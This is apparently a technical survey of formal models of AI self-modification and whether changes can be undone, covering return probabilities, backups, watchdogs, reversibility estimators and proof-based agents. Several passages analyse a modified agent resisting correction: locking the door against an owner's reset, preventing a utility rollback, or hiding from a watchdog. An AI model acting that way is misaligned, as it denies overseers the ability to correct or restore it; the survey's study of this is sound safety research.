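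The designer can also define return as reaching any of several accepted versions. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) requires a robot to be able to return to a set of safe states instead of one home state. In a simulation on Martian terrain, a robot without this requirement soon reached a place with no safe path onward. A robot that required a way back but ignored whether the states along it were safe also failed, because its model wrongly treated every state as reachable. For a program, the set might contain every version that an operator has approved.

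Krakovna and colleagues propose giving a state partial credit of e^(−d), where d is its distance from the target, for large state spaces in which the agent may never reach the exact target state. This would be useful for weights, because two long lists of numbers seldom match exactly. But a modeller would have to choose the distance measure carefully, since changing one important weight can alter behaviour more than slightly changing thousands of others.

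They claim that this measure equals ordinary reachability when only an exact match earns credit. Their proof counts every step after the first arrival as a success, so it needs the agent to be able to stay at the target. A restored program may not last, because if the old program chose the upgrade in some situation and nothing relevant has changed, it will choose the upgrade again. A modeller who wants a lasting return must therefore require the state to remain in T for some period.

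### Recovering value without recovering the code

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, define recoverability by performance. An agent follows any policy, however bad, for t − 1 steps, and then the optimal policy takes over. The environment is recoverable if the value available at that point approaches what an agent that had acted optimally from the start would have:

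sup over π of |E^{π*}[V*(h_t)] − E^π[V*(h_t)]| → 0 as t → ∞

Here h_t is the history before step t, π* is the optimal policy, and V* is the best value available after a history, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The definition again uses a free controller, because it replaces the bad policy with the best one. The agent doesn't have to revisit any particular state.

The discount can make this condition strict. With γ = 0.9, a mower that is already on the lawn has a scaled value of 1. A mower whose bad policy has kept it in the shed has a value of 0.9, since it needs one step to drive out. The gap stays at 0.1 however large t becomes, so even the fenced garden is not recoverable in this sense. Leike and colleagues explain that recovery must get faster over time when the agent's planning horizon stays fixed. If the horizon keeps growing, the lost step matters less and less and the gap closes.

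### When two histories count as the same

Because histories never recur, a history-based model needs a rule for treating different histories as equivalent. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) groups them with a map from each history to a state. A return then occurs when a later history maps to the same state as an earlier one.

The map must not group histories that lead to different futures. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) gives a suitable condition, which is that all histories in a group must give the same probabilities for the next group and reward after each action. This condition covers how the world responds to actions but not which actions the agent will take, so a model of self-modification needs a matching condition for the agent.

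In the policy model of Everitt and colleagues, the simplest condition is that the same policy name is in force. This means the code is identical, but behaviour can still differ because a policy can respond to the whole history. For example, a program might mow for its first 100 steps and then stay in the shed. Reloading the same file at step 101 won't make it mow again if it still has access to its full history.

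For identical behaviour, the policies must agree on everything that could happen next. Let π be the policy in force after history h, and π′ the policy in force after a later history k. Their behaviour is the same if

π(hg) = π′(kg) for every continuation g

where hg is the history h followed by g. A learning program with the same code as before will usually fail this test if it has learned something in the meantime. The operator would have to remove the new experience from the history that the program reads, or make the program ignore it.

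### How soon and how likely

Even with T and the acting parties fixed, the definition of "recoverable" needs a deadline and a threshold. Moldovan and Abbeel's main definition requires only eventual return, but they note that a stricter version could require it within H steps. Eventual return may be of little use if the successor controls something dangerous in the meantime.

Krakovna and colleagues' factor γ^N is a different kind of deadline. If the discount means that the process has a 1 − γ chance of ending at every step, as *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) also interprets it, then γ^N is the chance that the process has not ended before a return at step N. With γ = 0.9, the process ends after nine steps on average.

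Discounting combines the probability and speed of return in one score. With a discount factor of 0.9, a certain return in seven steps scores 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, and a 53 per cent chance of return in one step scores about the same. A modeller who needs to distinguish these cases should use a fixed deadline and report the probability separately.

Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *EvoUndo*, make most of these choices explicit for agents built around a language model. Such an agent can edit its prompts, tools and settings. A recording program w saves information before a modification m, and a recovery program u later tries to undo it. Leaving out some bookkeeping, m is recoverable if there are suitable programs w and u such that

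Pr over z drawn from Q [u(m(z), w(z)) ≃ z] ≥ δ

Here Q is a range of starting states in which somebody might apply the modification, and ≃ is an equivalence that ignores details such as file timestamps. Like the definition of a free controller, this one requires only that good programs exist, but it limits the choice to a fixed set of recording and recovery commands.

In tests by Sah and colleagues, a language model made one attempt at each of 600 tasks. It produced 478 useful modifications, but 197 of these came with recovery programs that failed. To pass, a recovery program had to succeed in at least 19 of 20 states in each of two test sets. A separate solver could find working recovery programs for 48 of the 197 failures using the original commands, and for 191 after the researchers added more commands. The modifications were the same in both cases, so whether they counted as recoverable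 depended on the commands available for undoing them.

### The information condition

A modeller can check whether the old code is recoverable at all before working out who would restore it. In a simple example from Sah and colleagues, an agent changes a time limit from 30 seconds to 60. The new setting contains only the number 60, so no recovery program can determine the old limit unless the agent or somebody else recorded it.

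Algorithmic information theory makes this precise for whole programs. Let c₀ be the old code and z the present augmented state. As *On Empirical Entropy* (2011) defines the notation, K(c₀ | z) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs c₀ when given z, and K(c₀) is the length of the shortest that does so with no such help. *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010) then defines the information in z about c₀ as

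I(z : c₀) = K(c₀) − K(c₀ | z)

Suppose that a procedure of ℓ bits can rebuild c₀ from z. The shortest such procedure can't be longer, so K(c₀ | z) is at most ℓ, apart from a small constant k that depends on the programming language. Substituting this into the definition gives

I(z : c₀) ≥ K(c₀) − ℓ − k

The information condition is that a short procedure can rebuild the old code only if the state still holds nearly all the information in it. No paper on self-modification states this condition, but it follows directly from the definition. If the old code is an incompressible megabyte and the restore procedure is a kilobyte long, the state must hold about 99.9 per cent of the information in the old code.

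The state can contain the information without a backup file. If the upgrade changed one line of a long program, a note of the old line is enough, because the successor contains almost everything else. The state also contains the information if a fixed training program and a stored seed would reproduce the old weights from data still on the disk. Rebuilding them might take months, but the condition doesn't limit computing time.

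Two strings can have a lot of mutual information even when very little of it can be extracted as a separate string common to both (*Information Distance*, 2010). A state that holds half the information about the old code therefore doesn't necessarily contain a working half of the program, and may be of little use.

Further computation won't restore lost information, because processing data with a fixed computable function can't create algorithmic information, apart from small error terms (*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). A successor could guess the missing bits at random, but if 100 bits are missing, each guess has about a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being right. In practice, the missing information has to come from outside z. If an operator has a copy and the modeller includes the operator's disk in x, that copy is already part of the state.

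In Everitt and colleagues' policy model, a short action can restore a whole program because the agent only has to output the old policy's name, and the map ι from names to policies supplies the rest. The agent can't alter ι, so the map is a permanent backup of every policy that has a name. Similarly, Ring and Orseau's environment that deletes a program for one step must keep the information needed to restore it.

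Training usually discards information. In *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015) point out that an ideal training method would take every starting set of weights to the same best result, so nobody could tell which weights it started from. They study a common method that, like the mower's training rule, uses momentum. With exact arithmetic, anyone who has the final weights, the momentum and the training data can run it backwards step by step.

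Because computers round numbers, multiplying the momentum by 0.9 at each step loses a fraction of a bit, and the resulting errors grow exponentially in the backward run. Maclaurin and colleagues fix this by storing exactly what the rounding discards. The stored information averages log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits, per weight per step, compared with 32 bits for a full copy of each weight at every step.

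Their method can recover every earlier version. After about 210 steps, however, it has stored more than 32 bits per weight, so an ordinary copy takes less space for somebody who wants only the starting weights. Sah and colleagues also found that plain copies did better than their recovery programs. When later edits had changed other parts of the system, restoring saved copies of the affected parts worked in all 300 tests, while the recovery programs worked in 243. When later edits had changed the same parts, the copies worked in 159 tests and the programs in 131.

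The information condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the successor never opens a perfect backup, the condition holds and S is still 0.

### An upgrade with a backup and a watchdog

An invented example shows how far apart the versions of return probability can be. A program installs an upgrade, which works with probability 0.9 and crashes with probability 0.1. A backup of the old code remains on the disk. At each step, these things happen in order:

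1. The disk loses the backup with probability 0.01, after which nobody can restore the old code.
2. If the backup survives and the upgrade is working, the upgrade restores the old code with probability 0.05.
3. If the backup survives and the upgrade has crashed, a watchdog program restores the old code with probability 0.5.

The target set is identical code, and there is no deadline. A working upgrade restores the old code at any given step with probability 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495, and nothing changes with probability 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405. Its overall chance of return, r, therefore satisfies

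r = 0.0495 + 0.9405r

so r = 0.0495/0.0595, or about 0.832. For a crashed upgrade, the same calculation gives 0.495/0.505, or about 0.980. The working upgrade is less likely to give way to the old code, because the watchdog responds only to crashes.

Weighting the two outcomes gives

0.9 × 0.832 + 0.1 × 0.980 = 0.847

A free controller would make a working upgrade restore the backup at once, which succeeds with probability 0.99. It can do nothing about a crashed upgrade, so that term stays the same and the total rises to 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.980 = 0.989. Without the watchdog, the old code never replaces a crashed upgrade, and the second term disappears from both totals.

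| | The successor acts | A free controller acts |
|---|---|---|
| No watchdog | S = 0.749 | F = 0.891 |
| Watchdog running | O = 0.847 | J = 0.989 |

If the designer requires a return probability of at least 0.95, the upgrade passes when the calculation assumes a free controller with the watchdog running, but fails when it uses the actual successor, even though the machine, backup and watchdog are the same in both. If the successor never restored the backup, its return probability would fall to 0.098, all of it from crashes, while the free controller's would still be 0.989.

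F is higher than O here, but this depends on how often the upgrade crashes. If it crashed half the time, F would fall to 0.495 and O would rise to 0.906.

The designer could meet the threshold without a free controller by raising the working upgrade's chance of restoring the backup from 0.05 to about 0.18 per step. Reducing the chance of losing the backup from 0.01 to 0.001 per step would also work, giving a return probability of 0.982 with the original successor.

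A deadline lowers the successor's return probability further. With the watchdog running, it is 0.812 within 50 steps and 0.441 within 10. Discounting by 0.9 per step gives 0.341, because a working upgrade that does restore the old code takes about 17 steps on average. For the free controller, discounting gives 0.882, so the upgrade would now fail the 0.95 threshold in both cases.

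## Which modifications the models count as recoverable

In the upgrade example, the modeller could choose every probability freely, but the rules of the formal models of self-modification often fix the return probability at 0 or 1. None of the papers calculates F, S or O (the return probabilities for a free controller, for the successor alone and for the successor with an outside party). The verdicts below are derived from the papers' definitions, and the worked numbers are invented.

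### Naming the old program again

In the policy model of Everitt and colleagues, every action includes the name of the next policy. Suppose the mower has changed from the commuter program to the camper program. A free controller can undo the change by naming the commuter in its next action, whatever else the mower does in that step. So if the target set is identical code, F is 1 for any change away from a named policy, even with a deadline of one step.

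The camper always names itself, so S is 0. If the successor were a program that names the commuter whenever it rains, S would be the chance of rain before the deadline. With a 10 per cent chance of rain at each step and a deadline ten steps away, S would be about 65 per cent.

Return may be harder if the world has to match as well, but the modification is not the cause. Under modification independence, the garden responds in the same way whichever programs the mower has run. A free controller can name the commuter at every step and use its world actions to drive back to the shed. From the lawn, with the pond open, it succeeds with probability 0.9, the same as without the modification. If every program under consideration has a name, the augmented process is communicating if and only if the outside world is.

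A free controller can't recover the code of a policy that has no name. Some policies must lack names, and an agent could start with one of them and be unable to return to it after naming a successor. A named policy might still behave identically from then on, because the two policies may differ only on histories that can no longer occur.

### After a switch to a utility of 1

The chess player in Everitt and colleagues' example types one command to replace its utility function, which returns the latest reward, with the constant 1. A free controller could use the same command to restore the old function, so F returns to 1 after one step.

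S depends on how the altered player values its options. With the constant function u′ and γ = 0.9, a realistic or ignorant player values every action at 10, including the one that restores the old function, because it scores every future step with u′. If the player keeps its current function whenever its options tie, S is 0. If a realistic player tosses a coin at each step to choose between the two functions, the old one returns within ten steps with probability above 99.9 per cent, and the player then has no reason to give it up again. Whether the change is permanent therefore depends on the tie-breaking rule, which a designer might easily treat as unimportant.

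A hedonistic player scores the next step with the function it is about to adopt. Its current function doesn't affect the choice, so its reason for abandoning the old function is also a reason not to restore it. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 per move, restoring the old function for one step and then switching to u′ again is worth 0.5 + 9 = 9.5, while keeping u′ is worth 10. S is 0 unless the player is certain of a reward of 1.

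Everitt and colleagues remark that the altered player only has to make sure nobody changes its function back, although their model leaves out that possibility. Suppose an owner could reset the function and disable the command. Doing so would lower the hedonistic player's expected total from 10 to 5, so the player has a reason to prevent the reset. Since u′ assigns the same value to all chess moves, the player could lose any number of games in the attempt without reducing its utility.

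A realistic player with u′ has no such reason. It expects 10 whether or not the owner resets it, because u′ gives 1 even to histories in which somebody has replaced u′. Everitt and colleagues left open the question of when an altered agent would resist further change and when it would be indifferent, and this partly answers it.

### A successor with different goals

Most utility functions produce fewer ties than u′. Theorem 16 guarantees that the successors of an optimal realistic agent act as well as the agent itself would, judged by the agent's utility function. The proof holds even if the designers didn't write that function. A modeller can therefore treat the moment just after a modification as the first time step and apply the theorem to a successor with a new utility function, u₂. The successor will name the old policy only if that policy would do as well by u₂ in every situation that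 could follow.

Suppose the camper's successor earns a point for each step that it begins in the shed. It is in the fenced garden's shed, where staying forever is worth 10 points. If it instead stays for one step and names the camper as its successor, it earns one point now and one at the next step, when the camper drives out to the lawn for good. That is worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 points, so the successor gives up 8.1 points by restoring the old program.

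The theorem covers only the agent's own choices. To include an owner who might reload the camper program, the modeller can use Ring and Orseau's value function, in which the environment decides which program runs next. Say that the owner may come once, at the end of this step, with probability p. The mower can stay put and earn its point, or spend the step locking the door and earn nothing:

Stay: 1 + 0.9 × [p × 1 + (1 − p) × 10] = 10 − 8.1p

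Lock: 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

The mower locks the door if p is above about 0.12, only because it expects the camper to spend less time in the shed. It has no special goal of surviving or keeping its code.

An ignorant successor would never lock the door, because it expects to keep sitting in the shed whatever the owner does. Both successors have the same goal, and neither has a reason to restore the camper, but the owner can easily restore it only if the successor is ignorant.

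A realistic agent would not have chosen a conflicting goal, so this situation can only start with an operator's update, a hardware fault or a predecessor that forecast badly. If the update corrected a mistake, the resistance is useful because it also protects the corrected goal from an accidental rollback.

A successor also doesn't always resist restoring the old program. If u₂ is the old utility function divided by two, the old program does equally well by it, so the successor is indifferent. A successor that optimises imperfectly may restore the old program even at a loss. By the reasoning of Tětek and colleagues, one that tolerates a loss of 0.1 could accept a plan that reinstates the camper 42 steps later, because 8.1 × 0.9⁴² is about 0.097. The bound allows such a plan but doesn't imply that it is likely.

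### When the environment writes the code

Ring and Orseau's "simpleton" always takes the same action and proposes itself as the next program. If the environment normally installs whatever the agent proposes, a free controller could restore the original program in one step by proposing it, so F is 1. S is 0 because the simpleton never proposes the original program.

If we add a watchdog that installs the original with probability 0.02 at each step, whatever the agent proposes, O is 1 with no deadline, about 0.87 within 100 steps and 0.18 within ten. The simpleton cannot change these figures, but a successor with goals of its own might find a way to hide from the watchdog. If it reduced the watchdog's success rate to 0.001 per step, the chance of return within 100 steps would fall below 0.1. An outside party may therefore find it easier to recover from a modification that ruined the agent than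 from one that left it capable.

The environment that deletes a program for one step and then restores it gives a different pattern. While the program is missing, a successor or a free controller has no action to choose. F and S are both 0 and O is 1 if the modeller treats the restoring mechanism as an outside party, but all three are 1 if it is treated as an ordinary law of the world. Ring and Orseau's formula uses one probability distribution for everything the environment does, so it gives O directly, but the modeller must decide what to remove from it to find F and S.

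### When the environment runs the code

In Orseau and Ring's space-time embedded model, the only choice is that of the initial program, so F is undefined after the start. S and O also merge, because the model draws no line between what the successor does and what its surroundings do to it. The only return probability left is

R = Pr(the agent's part of the environment enters T within H steps)

If the environment is deterministic and the modeller knows its full state, R is either 0 or 1. It is between 0 and 1 only when the modeller is uncertain, for example about the cells around the agent or whether a glider is approaching.

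Return in this model doesn't require a backup or a decision to use one. Orseau and Ring suggest asking which environments are most likely to have generated a given agent's bits. The answer would also be relevant to return, because an environment that still contains the process that made the agent may make it again, just as a factory can replace a lost machine without keeping a copy of it.

### Patterns that can never recur

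The Game of Life is one extreme because some configurations of its grid cannot arise from any earlier configuration. Mathematicians call such a configuration a Garden of Eden, since it can exist only at the beginning. An orphan is a finite pattern that cannot arise from any earlier configuration, whatever surrounds it.

Edward Moore and John Myhill proved the Garden of Eden theorem in the early 1960s. It states that a cellular automaton has Gardens of Eden if and only if it has "twins", two different finite patterns that always lead to the same result (Beer, 2022, *Cultivating the Garden of Eden*). In Life, an empty 5 × 5 square and the same square with only its middle cell switched on are twins. The lone cell dies at the next step without affecting any neighbour, so nothing later depends on whether it was there.

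We can see why twins imply orphans by counting patterns. A large square can be divided into m² blocks of 5 × 5 cells. Each block has 2²⁵ settings, but two of them are twins, so at most 2²⁵ − 1 can differ in their effects. The large square can therefore produce at most (2²⁵ − 1)^(m²) patterns in the inner square of side 5m − 2, whose next state depends only on cells in the large square. The inner square has 2^((5m−2)²) possible patterns. When m is above about 465 million, that is more than the large square can produce, so at least one pattern has no predecessor.

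This argument guarantees an orphan only in a square more than two billion cells wide, but known ones are much smaller. Roger Banks found the first in 1971, a 33 × 9 pattern with 226 cells switched on. Beer lists 35,550 that fit in a 10 × 10 square and reports that none fits in a 7 × 7 square, a check that took several years. The 8 × 8 and 9 × 9 cases were still unresolved.

If a modeller chooses an orphan as the agent's initial program in this grid, the program can't last even one step, because a pattern that stayed the same would be its own predecessor, and an orphan has none. Once the program has changed, R for identical code is 0, whatever the deadline. Another part of the grid might hold a complete coded description of the pattern, which would satisfy the information condition, but nothing that follows the grid's rule could build the pattern from it. Only somebody outside the grid could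 restore the pattern, by setting the cells directly.

Changing the middle cell of an empty 5 × 5 square has no effect after the next step, so the grid's future is the same as if the cell had been left alone. By the theorem, an automaton has modifications that vanish in this way exactly when it has patterns that can't come back.

In *Structure and computability of preimages in the Game of Life*, Salo and Törmä (2023) prove that recognising orphans, patterns with no predecessor, is coNP-complete. Exhibiting a predecessor confirms that a pattern has one, but there is no known fast way to show that none exists. They also prove that no program can always decide whether a predecessor exists for patterns that repeat endlessly across the infinite grid.

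Salo and Törmä also construct a configuration that repeats every 6,210 cells in one direction and every 37,800 in the other. It has predecessors on the infinite grid, but none of them is periodic. On a finite grid of that size with opposite edges joined, every arrangement corresponds to a periodic one on the infinite grid, so the configuration has no predecessor in the finite model. Modellers often use such finite grids for convenience, and doing so can make it impossible to return to a configuration that could be reached again on the infinite grid.

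A pattern that has a predecessor won't necessarily return either. An empty grid stays empty forever, so no pattern that was there before will reappear.

### Patterns that always recur

At the opposite extreme, every configuration of a reversible automaton has exactly one predecessor. Some reversible rules, such as Critters, behave much like Life.

A finite grid has only finitely many configurations, so the sequence must eventually repeat one. The first to repeat must be the starting configuration, because any other would then have two different predecessors. Every configuration therefore recurs, so if there is no deadline, R is 1 for identical code, and even for code and world together.

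The wait can be very long. A 10 × 10 grid has 2¹⁰⁰ configurations (about 1.3 × 10³⁰), and working through all of them at a billion steps per second would take about 40 trillion years. This grid never loses information, so its state always contains enough to reconstruct the old program, but that doesn't make a return likely within any useful deadline.

The agent's own square can return to its old contents sooner than the whole grid does. Each configuration in which a square of l cells contains the old program has a waiting time until the square next contains it. No configuration can belong to two of these waits, so their sum can't exceed the total number of configurations, and the average wait is at most 2^l steps. This average includes cases where the square doesn't change at all. The limit is about 34 million steps for a 5 × 5 square, but for a 1,000-byte program it is 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ steps, which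 is too high to be useful in practice.

When the grid's full configuration recurs, the grid makes the same modification again. It cannot contain a record of the earlier occurrence, because that record would make the two configurations different.

### Six modifications

Practical cases usually fall between these extremes, but whether they count as recoverable still depends on who can act and what has to match. The simplest case is a patch made after saving a copy of the original, which works like the upgrade in the earlier example.

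Deleting the restoration routine may have no immediate effect, because the agent's ordinary behaviour stays the same, but it matters after the next modification. If the agent has a general command for writing to its disk, a free controller can still use it to copy the old file back. If only the routine had permission to overwrite the program, F falls to 0. In the upgrade example, only the watchdog could then restore the old code, and only if it has its own routine.

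Erased memory is harder to restore, since the agent may not know that anything is missing. Orseau and Ring describe an environment that eventually switches the agent's memory at every step between a history of all-0 observations and one of all-1 observations. They argue that an agent built to predict its observations would find nothing wrong with either history, even if it had a reliable watch. In their model the agent can influence its memory only through the environment, so even a free controller can restore erased memory only if the environment holds a copy and writes it back.

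Whoever restores the memory also has to decide what to do about events since the erasure. Reloading the old copy discards them, and adding them to the copy produces a memory the agent never had before. Orseau and Ring call a history "true" only if, at every step, it has contained one entry for each step up to then and kept all its earlier entries. By that definition, a history that the environment has once cut short can never be true again, even if the missing entries are restored perfectly.

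The policy model fixes the interpreter ι. If somebody replaces it with ι′, naming the old program p gives the policy ι′(p), which may differ from ι(p). A free controller that can't reinstall ι then needs another program q such that ι′(q) = ι(p). If ι′ can run any program, q exists, because it can consist of an emulator for ι with p attached. But q may run more slowly than p did, which could matter if the environment keeps changing while q runs.

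Messages and copies can remain after the code is perfectly restored. A recipient cannot unread a message, and a copy of the successor on another machine may reinstall itself. Suppose that at each step, an operator restores the old program with probability a if the successor is running, and a remote copy replaces the old program with probability b if the old program is running. In the long run, the old program runs for a fraction a/(a + b) of the time. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, this is about 83 per cent, even though the old program returns at least once with probability 1.

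In the table, the successor after a change of goals is assumed to be realistic, and the target is the old code unless an entry lists a different one.

| Modification | Free controller | Successor alone | Successor with an outside party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch with a copy kept | Yes, while the copy lasts | Only if the patched program restores the copy | Yes, if the outsider can reach the copy and the program file |
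| Rewritten utility function | Yes, if the old function has a name or a copy | After a switch to u′, depends on how it breaks ties; with a conflicting goal, no | Yes, unless the successor prevents it |
| Deleted restore routine | Yes, if another command can write the program file | Only if its program uses that other command | Yes, if the outsider has a separate routine |
| Erased memory | Only if a copy exists and the environment can write it back | Only if it also looks for the copy | Yes, with a copy, though recent events may be missing |
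| Changed interpreter | Text: yes. Behaviour: with the old interpreter or an emulator | Behaviour: only if it installs one of these | Behaviour: yes, if the outsider has the old interpreter |
| Messages sent or copies made before restoration | Code: yes. World: only if it can erase every trace | Code: only if it chooses to. World: very unlikely | Code: yes, but a surviving copy may undo it. World: rarely |

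## Judging recoverability before making the change

These verdicts assume that the modeller knows the rules of the system. An agent about to edit itself, or an operator about to approve the edit, usually doesn't, and has to judge the chance of returning to the earlier state in advance. One option is to learn from experience which actions can be undone, and another is to prove from the successor's code that the successor will behave well.

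### Learning from the order of events

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, train agents to recognise actions that they can't undo. They define the degree of reversibility of action a in state s as

φ_K(s, a) = sup over π of Pr(s recurs within K steps | take a in s, then follow π)

Here F, the free controller's return probability, is the probability of returning to the exact starting state within K steps. With no limit on K, an action is reversible if F is 1 and irreversible if F is 0. A second version, φ_π, fixes the agent's policy π. It resembles S, the successor's return probability, except that the agent follows the same π before and after the action.

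Calculating either value exactly is hard, so Grinsztajn and colleagues estimate which of two states tends to come first. If every record shows the vase intact before it is broken and never the other way round, breaking it is probably hard to undo. Their precedence estimator ψ_π(s, s′) is the probability that s′ comes later than s, for randomly chosen visits to the two states in the same run. An action's score is the probability that the old state comes after the new one:

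φ̄_π(s, a) = E[ψ_π(s′, s)], where s′ is the state that follows a

In the fenced garden, the commuter goes back and forth between the shed and the lawn forever, so a randomly chosen visit to the shed is as likely to come after a randomly chosen visit to the lawn as before it. Driving out therefore scores 0.5. The camper drives out once and never returns to the shed, so the same action scores 0 in its records.

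Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that φ_π, the agent's chance of returning under its present policy, is at most twice the score. If an action scores 0.05, that chance is at most 0.1. A high score, however, doesn't guarantee a high chance of returning. Suppose a mower starts on the lawn, drives to the shed, drives back to the lawn and runs out of battery. The second drive scores 0.5, because one of the two visits to the lawn came before the visit to the shed, but the mower never returned to the shed afterwards.

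A low score also says little about F unless the agent sometimes tries everything. If it takes every action with probability at least ρ in every state, then

φ_K(s, a) ≤ 2φ̄_π(s, a)/ρ^K

This bound weakens quickly as K grows. One of the paper's examples is a push in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse and can get them stuck. The push takes at least 17 moves to undo. Even if an agent chose evenly among four moves, an action would have to score below about 3 in 100 billion for the bound to rule out a 17-step return.

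In practice, a neural network learns the order of events from pairs of observations that are at most a set number of steps apart. Grinsztajn and colleagues use its estimates either to penalise actions that look irreversible or to block them, in which case the agent draws another action. The results in simulation were good:

- An agent that received only the penalty, and no reward for the task, learned to balance a pole on a cart for the maximum of 200 steps.
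- With a limit of 50,000 steps, an agent that acted at random but had its worst actions blocked kept the pole up seemingly without end. The estimator had learned from random runs averaging only 20 steps. Two standard learning methods reached at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps.
- In a grid where walking on grass ruins it, an agent with the block learned to reach its goal without ruining any grass during training, though it learned more slowly.
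- On a set of 1,000 Sokoban levels, adding the penalty improved a standard agent, which then solved all of them consistently.

Grinsztajn and colleagues warn that the network's predictions can reflect an agent's habits rather than facts about the world, as they would if it were trained on the camper's records. To counter this, they rely on the agent's policy changing during training and on a bonus for varied behaviour. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the fixed time window, which misses returns that take a long route, and the single threshold for every state. It replaces the network with a running estimate of how often the agent gets back and an explicit rollback. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) also trains a classifier, but uses it to check whether the agent's current state is irreversible.

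### Exploration that ends in destruction

The estimator in the grass experiment learned from agents that wandered at random and trampled the grass. This does no harm in a simulator, but an agent that has to learn from its own irreversible mistakes may not survive them.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a general result of this kind in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the value of its policy approaches, with probability 1, the best value available from its current position. An agent in a trap can still meet this standard, as in "Heaven or Hell".

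Under the theorem, any given event, such as the agent's destruction, will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible. An event stays accessible if the agent keeps meeting some recognisable situation in which a fixed course of action, lasting a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε. Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated if its destruction becomes inaccessible, since an advanced agent in the real world that could no longer destroy itself would have lost much of its ability to act.

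The proof first shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must repeat every course of action infinitely often in any situation that keeps recurring, including actions that might destroy it. Suppose the agent has followed some course of action 20 times in such a situation and then stops. There is a computable environment that would have looked the same so far, but in which the 21st attempt brings the maximum reward for ever. An agent that never makes that attempt falls short of the optimum there, so it can't be asymptotically optimal. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent (ε = 0.01), its chance of surviving 500 attempts is about 0.7 per cent.

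This argument depends on what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption, that the agent's value in its true environment never approaches the maximum. An agent already getting nearly the maximum reward would have little to gain from another attempt. The assumption could fail for a reward seeker with access to Ring and Orseau's delusion box. However, the known asymptotically optimal agents try everything whether or not the assumption holds. For agents that are optimal only on average over time, a slightly weaker theorem holds, which requires the dangerous situation to recur with a positive long-run frequency.

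Because the theorem covers any event, it also applies to backups, although the paper doesn't discuss them. If the agent keeps getting chances to delete its last backup, it will eventually delete it, and the same is true of restoring the backup. The theorem doesn't determine which will happen first, or how soon. It also assumes the agent's policy is fixed, so it covers files the agent keeps in its environment but not edits to the program it is running.

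An agent can avoid this outcome by giving up asymptotic optimality. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives either 0 forever or 0 until some unknown time and 1 after that. A Bayesian agent with a discount factor of 0.9 initially finds the second action worth trying. But if it tries at step 100 and gets no reward, it assigns a probability of only 1 in 103 to the action ever giving one. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent can reasonably stop trying, at the risk of missing the reward permanently.

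Cohen and colleagues propose another agent, Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more, and in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor while deferring less and less. Its exploration is only as safe as the mentor's choices. For self-modification, the mentor could be an operator who chooses which edits to try, but the operator would still need a way to judge them.

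### When the change reaches the estimator

A learned estimate has further problems when the action edits the agent. The points in this part come from the definitions above, not from a paper.

The records come from the old policy. Driving out scores 0.5 on the commuter's records, but if the mower has since installed the camper program, S depends on a program that produced none of that data.

Records of past upgrades can mislead in the opposite direction. If an operator has installed versions 1 to 9 in order and never needed to go back, later versions always follow earlier ones in the records, and each upgrade scores 0, even though an operator with copies could have restored any earlier version. Adding random edits would help distinguish an order the operator followed out of habit from one that was necessary, but a cautious designer wants to avoid random edits to a running program.

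The edit may also replace the estimator. This doesn't affect an estimate the agent has already made, but the successor will use the new estimator for its own decisions. If the new estimator wrongly scores every action as reversible, the successor may rely on it to make a second edit that can't be undone, even if the first edit was easy to undo.

If an operator restores the agent's memory along with its code, an estimator trained on the agent's log will have no examples of returns to an earlier state, however often they occur. The log therefore has to be kept where neither the edit nor the restoration can alter it.

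A designer who can copy the whole system can avoid some of this by running the actual successor in a sandbox. If 59 independent trials all end in a return, the designer can reject a return probability below 0.95 at the usual 5 per cent level, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. This assumes that the sandbox matches the real surroundings and that the successor behaves the same way in both. Each trial must also last as long as the deadline.

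### Agents that act only on proof

A proof needs no trials. Fallenstein and Soares study an agent that changes itself only after proving that the change is safe. It has three parts:

- a fallback policy, which gives a default action for each observation, and might simply do nothing;
- a suggester, a clever but untrusted program that proposes another action and a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's;
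- a verifier, which checks the proof and, if it is valid, lets the agent take the proposed action.

If the proof is invalid or missing, the agent uses the fallback. As long as its formal theory proves only true statements, the agent does at least as well as the fallback, however bad the suggester is.

Each action settles both what the agent does to the world and what state it leaves itself in, so a rewrite is just another action. Suppose that after observation o the agent takes action a, which installs the policy π′. Its expected utility is

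EU(o, a) = P′(∗) · EU′_∗ + Σ over o′ of P′(o′) · EU′(o′, π′(o′))

The sum covers the normal case, in which the agent sees o′ next and then follows π′. The first term covers a breakdown of the boundary between agent and environment, after which observations and actions no longer describe the agent's behaviour. P′(∗) is the probability of a breakdown and EU′_∗ is the expected utility if it happens.

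Suppose that an upgrade has a 2 per cent chance of corrupting the program and is otherwise worth 0.8. If corruption is worth 0, the upgrade is worth 0.784. If a watchdog would probably restore the old program, making corruption worth 0.5, the upgrade is worth 0.794. The model includes recovery only through the value assigned to corruption, so somebody has to estimate the probability of recovery separately.

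### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose the successor is also a suggester-verifier agent. To approve it, the present agent has to prove that the successor will do at least as well as its own fallback. A person would argue that whatever the successor proves is true, and that it departs from the fallback only when it has proved that doing so is no worse. The agent can verify the second claim by reading the successor's code, but for the first it needs an axiom that whatever the successor's theory proves is true.

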